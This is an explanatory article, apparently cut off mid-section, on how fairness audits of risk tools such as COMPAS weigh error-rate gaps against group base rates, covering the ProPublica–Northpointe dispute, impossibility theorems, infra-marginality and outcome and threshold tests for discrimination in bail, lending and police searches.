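# Justified and unjustified disparate impact: adjusting fairness audits for differences in group base rates

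## Error rates, base rates and the COMPAS dispute

A fairness audit compares how a decision tool treats different groups of people. Courts, banks and employers use such tools to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime, miss a loan payment or do a job well. Auditors often find that a tool makes one kind of mistake more often about one group than about another. Discrimination can cause this gap, but so can a difference between the groups in how often the predicted event occurs, even when the tool applies the same rule to everyone. Some auditors therefore adjust for that difference before they call a gap unjustified. The adjustment is contested because a group's higher rate may itself result from unfair treatment.

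The problem became famous through COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, rejected the finding. Both sides used the same records from one Florida county, and their main figures can all be calculated from a single table of counts.

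### From a score to a label

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores each defendant from 1 to 10 for risk, meaning that person's probability of reoffending given what the assessor knows about them. The questionnaire has 137 items, some answered by the defendant and some taken from criminal records. They include whether a parent ever went to jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, but none are about race. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, declined to publish its formula, though equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the items measure a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score.

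To turn a risk score into a yes-or-no recommendation, someone has to choose a threshold above which the tool recommends action, such as labelling a person high risk. COMPAS has two thresholds, which divide scores into low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to the story, merged the medium and high bands, so anyone with a score of 5 or more counted as flagged. The reporters based this choice on Northpointe's own guide for practitioners, according to which medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones.

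Judges can consider a flag but don't have to follow it. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, but judges in some states also saw them at sentencing. ProPublica described the case of Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. Zilly had accepted a plea deal after the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail, but the judge saw his high score for future violence, threw out the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score.

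### Four rates from one table

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request, kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, and searched court and jail records for later arrests. Its table of errors covers 7,214 people whom it treated as having two years of follow-up. The recorded outcome was a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. COMPAS is meant to predict new offences, which arrests measure imperfectly. These are the counts for the two largest groups.

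| | Low score (not flagged) | Medium or high score (flagged) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs. It was 51.4% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39.4% for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

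The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome who were flagged. Among defendants with no new arrest, the tool had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.8%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome who were flagged, which was 72.0% for Black defendants and 52.3% for white defendants. ProPublica reported the remainder, the 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants with a new arrest who had received a low score. Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be flagged, both among those who had a new arrest and among those who did not.

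A tool is calibrated if its scores match the observed rates in every group, so that about 60% of people given a score of 60% have the outcome. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not percentages, so a looser test is whether people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate in both groups. The table has only two score bands, so it allows only a rough check. Among flagged defendants, 63.0% of the Black group and 59.1% of the white group had a new arrest. Among those with low scores, the figures were 35.0% and 28.8%. The rates are close, and the remaining differences do not suggest that the tool exaggerated the rearrest risk of Black defendants as a group.

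### What each side claimed

ProPublica's case rested on false positives. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labeled higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. ProPublica was applying a standard that researchers soon called error rate balance, or equalized odds, which requires FPR and TPR to be equal across groups. Under COMPAS, the two groups' FPRs differ by 21 percentage points and their TPRs by 20.

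Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, a summary on the company's website, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and appeals to predictive parity, meaning that a flag is right equally often in each group. On this view, the error that matters is the share of flagged people who are not arrested again, which was 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants. The company also accused the journalists of ignoring base rates and of inflating the false positives by counting medium scores as flags.

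ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* addressed both charges. It answered the charge about base rates by citing a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal history and later arrest, in which Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because controlling for later arrest does not control for risk. Two people at equal risk may differ in whether they are later arrested.

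The reply also cited likelihood ratios (the TPR divided by the FPR) of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. These ratios show that a higher score raised the odds of a new arrest by a larger factor for white defendants, who started from lower odds. ProPublica wrongly concluded from them that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own table, the rates for defendants with higher scores were 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants.

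Critics objected to ProPublica counting medium scores as flags. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. ProPublica called this disparity starker, and the ratio did rise, from nearly two to one to three to one. But the gap in percentage points roughly halved, from 21 to 11. Anyone who sets a limit on acceptable gaps therefore has to specify whether it applies to the ratio or to the difference in percentage points.

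Academics then showed why the figures could not settle the dispute. In a Washington Post article, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reanalysed about 5,000 of the Broward cases. They found that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended, and that the two groups' rates were approximately equal at all ten score levels. They also reproduced ProPublica's gap in false positive rates, which was 42% for Black and 22% for white defendants in their slightly different sample. They argued that the first finding guarantees the second because the base rates differed, at 52% for Black and 39% for white defendants. If a score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, a larger share of the group with the higher base rate is flagged, including a larger share of its members who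 never reoffend.

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* counted four research groups that had reached this conclusion independently. They disagreed about how to respond. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who had proposed equal error rates as a definition of nondiscrimination with Moritz Hardt and Eric Price, said that without them one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. A flag was then right 69% of the time for Black defendants and still 59% for white defendants, so it no longer meant the same thing for both. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought it hard to call such a rule equitable. But they did not consider the original gap harmless, and suggested changing what happens to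 flagged defendants, for example by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring. They also did not clear COMPAS of bias, since nobody outside the company could inspect the formula.

### The tool and its data since 2016

Broward County told ProPublica in 2016 that it had not changed how it used the scores. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, has continued to defend the tool. *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, a CUNY teaching case, lists a 2024 statement from the company titled "Debunking Misconceptions About the COMPAS Core Instrument".

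Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's two-year file that critics, including Northpointe, had missed. ProPublica collected arrests up to the end of March 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. It dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. The file therefore included 998 rearrested people who should have been excluded, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The following figures exclude them.

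| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| FPR | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting the mistake does not change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people without a new arrest and the mistake added none of those. ProPublica's central finding therefore stands. Northpointe's is slightly weaker, because the difference between the groups in how often a flag proved right grows from about four points to six. Both base rates fall by eight or nine points, but the difference between them stays at about 12 points, so an adjustment based on that difference is largely unaffected.

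Other faults in the COMPAS data are harder to repair. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, object that the threshold was arbitrary and that the two-year window includes arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, when the pretrial decision no longer mattered. They add that US courts allow detention before trial on few grounds, mainly to prevent flight or violent crime. The general COMPAS score is a poor match for that purpose, because the arrests used to test it include misdemeanours as minor as driving with an expired licence. They consider the data a bad benchmark for new fairness methods. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, is less critical. It credits the data with drawing attention to a serious problem but doubts their value as an all-purpose test set. Researchers still use the data, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness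 Assessment* (2025) takes COMPAS as its real-world case study. The Broward figures are best read as a historical example with known defects, and they are weak evidence of how any court's tool performs today.

### Disparate impact and the question of base rates

In US law, disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a formally neutral practice. Some statutes make such harm unlawful unless whoever is responsible for the practice can justify it. Disparate treatment is a separate wrong: treating people differently because of their race or another protected trait. COMPAS did not ask about race, and ProPublica's complaint was about results, so the complaint resembles a disparate impact claim.

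Machine-learning papers often use "disparate impact" in a narrower sense, to mean the share of one group that gets the favourable result divided by the share of the other. In the Broward table, 41% of Black and 65% of white defendants had a low score, which gives a ratio of 0.63. This ratio does not depend on who was later arrested or on whether the disparity is justified. A low ratio may prompt a legal inquiry but is not enough to decide its outcome.

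In Broward County, the false positive rates differ by 21 points and the base rates by 12. To judge whether the first difference is justified, an auditor has to estimate how much of it comes from the second and decide how much of that part is acceptable. The table alone is not enough even for the estimate. COMPAS also produces a separate score for violent reoffending, and ProPublica's counts for it show false positive rates of 38% for Black and 18% for white defendants, a gap of 20 points. The base rates for violent arrests, at about 14% and 9%, differ by only five. The two gaps in false positive rates are thus nearly the same size despite very different gaps in base rates. To explain them, an auditor has to look at how risk is distributed within each group and where the threshold falls in that distribution.

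## Why one threshold produces unequal error rates

In this invented example, a tool with perfectly calibrated scores is used on two groups of 1,000 people each. In Group A, 500 people have a 60% risk of the outcome and 500 have a 20% risk. In Group B, 200 people have a 60% risk and 800 have a 20% risk. The tool flags anyone whose risk is above 50%, so in both groups it flags everyone at 60% and no one at 20%.

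| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, outcome occurs | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, outcome does not occur | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, outcome occurs | 100 | 160 |
| Not flagged, outcome does not occur | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| FPR | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| TPR | 75% | 42.9% |

The tool flags 200 of the 600 people without the outcome in Group A and 80 of the 720 in Group B. A person without the outcome is therefore three times as likely to be flagged in Group A, even though the tool treats people at the same risk alike. The gap arises because more of Group A's members are at 60% risk, including more of those who turn out not to have the outcome.

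In the example, the two groups' base rates differ by 12 percentage points, as they do in Broward County. Their false positive rates differ by 22 points, compared with 21 in Broward County. So a tool that applied one rule to everyone could have produced a gap as large as the one ProPublica found. The example can't show whether COMPAS is such a tool.

The gap in FPR does harm whatever its cause. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considered a policy that gives flagged defendants longer sentences. Among people who do not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in FPR. If a flag added 30 days in jail, people who do not reoffend would serve an average of 10 extra days in Group A and just over three in Group B.

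### Equal precision rules out equal error rates

Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. It is 60% in both groups, so the tool passes the test of predictive parity that Northpointe favoured. Chouldechova's paper gives an equation that ties precision to the error rates:

FPR = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × TPR

The equation comes from writing the ratio of false positives to true positives in two ways. The first is (1 − precision) ÷ precision, or 40 to 60 in the example. The second divides the FPR times the number of people without the outcome by the TPR times the number of people with it. Setting the two forms equal and solving for the FPR gives the equation. The FPR is (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × 0.75 = 33.3% for Group A and (0.28 ÷ 0.72) × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × 0.429 = 11.1% for Group B.

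If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, the middle term is the same for both but the first term differs. The groups therefore cannot have both the same FPR and the same TPR unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

The equation still allows one of the two error rates to be equal across groups, and it does not by itself determine how large the gap in the other must be. It also holds for every possible table of counts, including one from a tool built to discriminate, so the fact that the Broward figures satisfy it is no defence of COMPAS.

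Equalising one error rate can make another worse. Chouldechova calculated the effect of lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County to the white level while holding precision at the white group's 59%. The tool would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%.

Both error rates can be equalised if precision is allowed to differ between the groups. In the example, the tool could flag a random two-thirds of the people at 60% risk in Group A. In Group B it could flag everyone at 60% risk and one in eight of those at 20%. Both groups would then have an FPR of 22.2% and a TPR of 50%. But about 167 people at 60% risk in Group A would not be flagged, while 100 people at 20% risk in Group B would be, and precision in Group B would fall to 47%.

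Even then the tool would flag 33% of Group A and 30% of Group B. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) explain why the flag rates still differ in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. The share of a group that a tool flags is the base rate times the TPR, plus the share without the outcome times the FPR. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their flag rates can match only when TPR equals FPR. Such a tool flags people with and without the outcome equally often, so it does no better than random selection. This matters in the Netherlands, where the national human rights institute's framework calls for comparing flag rates when an agency uses profiling to choose whom to investigate. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's Research and Data Centre, recommend looking at base rates before relying on that comparison.

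### The same conflict without a threshold

Chouldechova's equation concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among the members of each group who receive a given score, the share with the outcome equals the score.
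- **Balance for the negative class:** people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that no score can meet all three conditions unless the available information predicts every outcome perfectly or the two base rates are equal. The scores in the example meet the first condition but fail the other two, because people without the outcome average 33.3% in Group A and 24.4% in Group B, and people with it average 50% and 37.1%.

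The proof uses the fact that if a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. Call the average score of people without the outcome x and the average score of people with it y. For Group A, calibration requires 0.60x + 0.40y = 0.40. For Group B, it requires 0.72x + 0.28y = 0.28. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so both equations must hold at once. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and many pairs of values would satisfy them.

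Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they don't guarantee that a given score meets them. Kleinberg and colleagues show this compatibility using the example of a useless score that assigns everyone the group average. They also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates. The paper doesn't recommend which condition to give up.

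*The Pokémon Theorem (2026)* extends the conflict from particular combinations of criteria to any finite checklist of them. It also cites a 2024 proof that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration.

### People far from the threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates are a poor measure of fairness, so the conflict these theorems establish between error rates and calibration matters little.

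Comparing error rates between groups can be misleading because of infra-marginality. A test of whether a tool holds two groups to the same standard would look at the margin, meaning people whose risk is close to the threshold, and check whether the tool starts flagging one group at a lower risk than the other. Error rates are averages over everyone, including people whose risk is so far from the threshold that no plausible change of standard would affect them. Economists had already encountered this problem in tests of human decisions, such as police searches.

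A change in who enters the data can change a group's error rate even when the tool stays the same. Suppose the police begin arresting members of Group A for petty offences, which adds 1,000 people at 10% risk. The tool flags none of them, and 900 do not have the outcome. Group A's FPR falls from 33.3% (200 of 600) to 13.3% (200 of 1,500). The group's FPR looks much better, although the arrests have arguably left the group worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar case involving low-level drug crimes.

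A 2023 edition of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, illustrates infra-marginality with diabetes. They estimated risk from age, body mass index and race, using survey data on about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had the disease. Under a medical recommendation to screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans would take the test. Among people without diabetes, the figures are 79% and 67%, so the FPRs differ by 12 points although the base rates differ by only two.

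Screening is worthwhile when the expected benefit of early treatment exceeds the cost of the test. If treatment is worth 50 times what the test costs, this justifies a 2% risk threshold for every patient, regardless of group. Screening equal shares of both groups would mean raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans with a risk above 2% would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans with a risk below 2% would be tested needlessly.

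The 2018 paper makes the same argument about bail, where it is harder to accept. Its model of the Broward data estimated the rate of new arrests for violent offences at 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants, both higher than the rates in ProPublica's table. It assumed a threshold of 25%, which amounts to detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. Equalising the false positive rates would require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. The paper's text reverses these two figures, but this must be a slip, because the reversed thresholds would widen the gap in false positive rates, and the paper goes on to say that white defendants face the stricter rule.

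Someone who takes an unnecessary blood test had a chance of benefiting from it, but in bail decisions, detention harms the defendant and benefits other people. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the benefit mostly stays within the defendant's community. This suggests that a single threshold serves each community as a whole, but a detained person who would have harmed no one gains little from it. The reply therefore leaves open whether a gap in error rates is fair when differences in risk explain it.

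The 2023 edition also contains a general theorem. For almost every set of risk distributions, the threshold rule that produces the best results gives the groups different false positive rates. "Almost every" is used here in the technical sense that the exceptions are so rare that a tiny change in the distributions would remove them. Exact equality would therefore be a coincidence, but the theorem alone doesn't establish how large the gap should be. Two groups with nearly the same distribution of risk will usually have nearly the same error rates, so a large gap between them would still call for an explanation.

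### Which gaps to expect

*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) describes a common situation in which an auditor can predict the direction of every gap. It requires two conditions. First, a given score must correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups, with higher scores corresponding to higher rates. Second, the scores must have a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that one group becomes steadily more common, relative to the other, as the score rises.

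Groups A and B meet the second condition. At a score of 20%, the share of Group A is 0.625 times the share of Group B (50% against 80%). At 60% it is 2.5 times as large (50% against 20%). When both conditions hold, the group with the higher base rate will have, at any threshold that separates people at all:

- a higher share of its members flagged
- a higher FPR and a higher TPR
- precision at least as high as the other group's
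- an equal or higher rate of the outcome among the people not flagged.

Camp also proves that at least one of the two error-rate gaps must reach a minimum size. Either the groups' FPRs differ by a factor of at least the ratio of their shares without the outcome, or their rates of missed cases differ by a factor of at least the ratio of their base rates. For Groups A and B, the first minimum is 72 ÷ 60, or 1.2, and the actual ratio of FPRs is 3. The second minimum is 40 ÷ 28, or 1.43, and the actual ratio of missed-case rates is 2.29.

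COMPAS approximately meets both conditions. Camp found that the ratio of Black to white defendants rises with the score, and that both minimums hold at ProPublica's threshold. But the minimums are low. The first, calculated from ProPublica's published table, is about 1.25, while the ratio of FPRs was 1.9, so most of the disparity is beyond what the theorem guarantees. That does not make the excess discriminatory, because the invented groups exceed their minimums by even more under a rule that treats them identically.

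For the same reason, an auditor cannot use the result to set an upper limit on the gap that risk can explain. Camp warns against using it to set expected ranges for disparities or as an excuse for not examining a tool for harm. It is most useful for checking the direction of a disparity. If a tool appears to meet both conditions but the group with the lower base rate has the higher FPR, the data contain a mistake or the tool is not applying one threshold.

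### Group C and the spread of risk

A group's base rate does not by itself determine its error rates. Group C has 1,000 members, all at 40% risk, so its base rate is 40%, the same as Group A's. The tool flags none of them at a threshold of 50%. The following table also includes a threshold of 30%, which flags the same members of Groups A and B because none of them have a risk between 30% and 50%.

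| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 28% | 40% |
| FPR, threshold at 50% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0% |
| TPR, threshold at 50% | 75% | 42.9% | 0% |
| FPR, threshold at 30% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 100% |
| TPR, threshold at 30% | 75% | 42.9% | 100% |

Groups A and C have the same base rate, but their FPRs differ by 33 points at one threshold and by 67 points in the opposite direction at the other. Group C also has a higher base rate than Group B but a lower FPR at the 50% threshold. This is consistent with Camp's theorem because Group C's scores do not meet the likelihood-ratio condition. Every member of Group C scores 40%, which is between the two scores found in the other groups.

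Group C differs in how widely its scores spread around their average. A wider spread puts more people above the threshold if the group's average risk is below it, and more people below the threshold if the average is above it. An audit that adjusts only for differences in average risk does not account for this effect. For instance, the tolerance parameter allows a set number of points of error-rate gap for each point of difference in average risk, so it would allow no gap between Groups A and C, which have the same average.

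### When the tool leaves information out

Group C's members might really be alike in every measurable respect, or they might differ as much as Group A's members do, with the tool lacking the information to tell them apart. The scores would be the same in both cases, because risk is a probability given what is known about a person. Leaving information out of a calibrated score narrows its spread but cannot change its average, which always equals the group's base rate.

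Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a bank could exploit this. The bank scores applicants by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default at the same rate, so the score is calibrated for both groups. But Black applicants tend to live in postcodes with high default rates, so the bank rejects nearly all of them, including many who would have qualified on their own records. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

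Suppose a bank uses postcodes to predict default and refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. Half of Group A lives in a neighbourhood with a default rate of 60% and half in one with a rate of 20%, so postcode separates its members well and the bank lends to half of them. All 1,000 members of Group C live in a mixed neighbourhood with a rate of 40%, so the bank lends to none of them. Income records, which the bank does not use, would divide Group C into 500 people at 60% risk and 500 at 20%. The score is calibrated in both groups and every applicant faces the same threshold, but the bank refuses 500 people it would have lent to had it looked at their income.

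An auditor who compared only applicants with the same score would find nothing wrong. One who compared FPRs would find 100% for Group C and 33.3% for Group A, and would suspect a problem unless they dismissed the gap as infra-marginality. With a threshold of 50%, the missing records would instead lead the bank to lend to everyone in Group C, including 500 people it would have refused with fuller information, and the group's FPR would be zero.

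A low false positive rate (FPR) can be a sign of bad predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this on the Broward data by merging low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger pools and giving everyone in a pool its average score. They measured the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, where 50% is no better than guessing. With the original scores, this chance was 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, so worse predictions for Black defendants do not explain their higher FPR. The two groups' FPRs became equal only when the figure for Black defendants had fallen to 57%, by which point the Black defendants above the threshold were no longer the riskiest ones.

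Such omissions need not be deliberate. A developer may not know that a variable matters, or may have no lawful way to collect it. Some omissions also damage calibration, which makes them easier to detect. In the diabetes example, a model without race underestimates the risk of Asian patients and overestimates that of white patients. A nominal threshold of 1.5% therefore corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. COMPAS is similarly miscalibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with 65% of men, so a single score threshold holds women to a stricter standard of risk.

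Group C's problem is harder to find because its scores are calibrated. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses (2017)* calls the guarantees of ordinary calibration "too coarse" and proposes multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated both within each group as a whole and within a large collection of overlapping subgroups. *Low-Degree Multicalibration (2022)* describes the fault that multicalibration guards against as algorithmic stereotyping, in which everyone in a varied group gets much the same prediction. The bank's score would fail this test if the subgroups included Group C's higher and lower earners. But defining those subgroups requires income records, which an auditor who receives only the bank's scores, decisions and recorded defaults does not have.

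## Comparing people at the same estimated risk

Error rates combine people close to the threshold with people far from it. An auditor can avoid this by comparing how the decision-maker treats members of two groups who have the same risk. A difference in base rates cannot explain a gap in treatment between people at equal risk. But the auditor cannot observe risk directly, so they have to estimate it or find a substitute.

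### Controlling for too little or too much

The usual substitute is a regression, a statistical model that estimates how decisions differ between groups among people who are otherwise alike in the recorded data. An auditor of a bank might compare Black and white applicants with the same income and credit history, and take any remaining gap in approval rates as evidence of discrimination. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, explain how the choice of control variables, here income and credit history, can mislead the auditor.

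Leaving out a relevant factor causes omitted-variable bias. For example, loan officers may look at applicants' payment histories, which the bank's data do not include. If one group has worse payment histories on average, officers will approve fewer of its members than the auditor would expect from the recorded data, and the shortfall will look like discrimination. Auditors can rarely measure everything a decision-maker knows, so most regressions of this kind have some omitted-variable bias.

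Controlling for an irrelevant factor causes what the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias. If an employer promotes every worker with a high-school diploma and nobody without one, and 60% of white workers and 30% of Black workers have diplomas, those are also the promotion rates. A regression that controls for diplomas will show no racial gap, because it compares Black and white workers with the same diploma status, who are all treated alike. Yet if a diploma has no bearing on how well people do the job, the auditor should have caught the rule. Ayres made this point about *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about such a rule. A regression that controls for neighbourhood will likewise fail to detect redlining.

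Some controls are plainly stand-ins for the protected trait, such as the pitch of a person's voice in a study of sex discrimination. Postcodes are harder to classify because they correlate with race where housing is segregated but may also help predict risk. Including them risks included-variable bias, and leaving them out risks omitted-variable bias. Ayres proposed including such variables but capping their influence at a level that can be justified, though any particular cap is hard to defend in practice.

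### Judging decisions by their results

The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test, which needs no controls and compares how often decisions about each group turn out well. If a bank holds two groups to the same standard, Becker argued, the borrowers it approves should repay at the same rate, even if one group is less creditworthy overall. A higher repayment rate among Black borrowers would suggest that the bank lent only to exceptionally good Black applicants. In policing, researchers compare hit rates, the share of searches that find drugs, weapons or other contraband. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence.

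The outcome test makes the same comparison as predictive parity, the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, and infra-marginality can make its results misleading too. Jung and colleagues give an example in which white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. If the bank lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance, white borrowers repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99%. The outcome test then suggests a double standard, although the bank applied the same rule to everyone.

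The outcome test can also misidentify which group faces discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Red drivers are searched more often and less successfully, so they appear to be the victims. These figures are consistent with police searching red drivers above a 30% risk and blue drivers above 35%. But if blue drivers' risks are more spread out, the figures are equally consistent with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would mean the police are discriminating against blue drivers.

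Such differences in spread could easily arise. If innocent members of one group expect unfair treatment, they may act as nervously as people who are hiding something, which makes it harder for officers to tell the innocent from the guilty.

### Inferring the thresholds

Simoiu and colleagues designed the threshold test to estimate the search thresholds themselves. Their model assumes that an officer who stops a driver estimates the chance that the driver has contraband, searches if the estimate exceeds a threshold, and finds contraband as often as the estimate implies. The threshold may differ by race and by police department, and a lower threshold for one race counts as discrimination.

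For each race in each department, the model has three unknowns (the average risk, the spread of risk and the threshold), but the data supply only two numbers, the search rate and the hit rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. The model therefore assumes that risk within each group follows a beta distribution, and that race and department affect its average and spread separately. If average risk is expressed as odds, the ratio between Black and white drivers is then the same in every department. These assumptions cut the unknowns to 606.

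They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% range for threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers differ by only three percentage points, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is less than half the threshold for white drivers. The outcome test also suggests discrimination against Asian drivers, even though their estimated threshold is close to that for white drivers.

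In Raleigh the two tests give opposite answers. Police there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. These hit rates suggest discrimination against white drivers. The model instead gives search thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests discrimination against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues found a plausible reason for the conflict. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers as in stops of white drivers. Such searches usually find contraband, so they raise the hit rate for Black drivers regardless of how officers treat doubtful cases.

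The authors concede that they cannot be sure which test is right about Raleigh. The estimates depend partly on the assumed curves, as two of them later acknowledged in their paper with Jung. The results held up when they let thresholds vary at random from stop to stop, but systematic variation could still bias them. If officers search more readily at night, and a larger share of the drivers they stop at night are Black, the model will estimate a lower threshold for Black drivers even if officers ignore race.

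### Requiring two signs of discrimination

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) presents a test with weaker assumptions. The test indicates discrimination only if officers search one group more often and those searches succeed less often. For loans, the signs are a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. If only one sign is present, the result is inconclusive.

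The proof relies on the monotone likelihood ratio, the condition in Camp's theorem that one group becomes steadily more common as risk rises. If both groups then face the same threshold, the group with the higher search rate will have a hit rate at least as high as the other group's. A group with a higher search rate and a lower hit rate must therefore face a lower threshold. The test requires only each group's search rate and hit rate, not data on individuals.

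Gaebler and Goel applied this test to 2.8 million stops made by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. Judged by hit rates alone, about a third of the agencies would have appeared to discriminate against white people in favour of Black people, which conflicts with most earlier research.

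This caution often makes the test inconclusive, as it is for Black drivers in Raleigh and for COMPAS at ProPublica's threshold, where Black defendants were flagged more often but their flags were also correct more often. The test also doesn't measure how large a double standard is.

The test can also be wrong if decision-makers find one group much easier to judge than the other. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank requires every applicant to have at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and to 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The second group gets fewer loans and repays more often, so the test indicates a double standard although there is none. Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data about online loans, law students' bar exams, COMPAS scores and police stops. It held approximately in all four, and in simulations based on those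 data the test was nearly always right when it was conclusive. A lender with worse information about one group, like the bank that scored Group C by postcode, could still violate the condition.

### Estimating risk and then comparing

Where detailed records exist, an auditor can estimate each person's risk and compare how people with the same estimated risk were treated. Jung and colleagues developed a version of this method, called risk-adjusted regression, for decisions with a clear and measurable aim, such as frisking people to find weapons. It has three steps.

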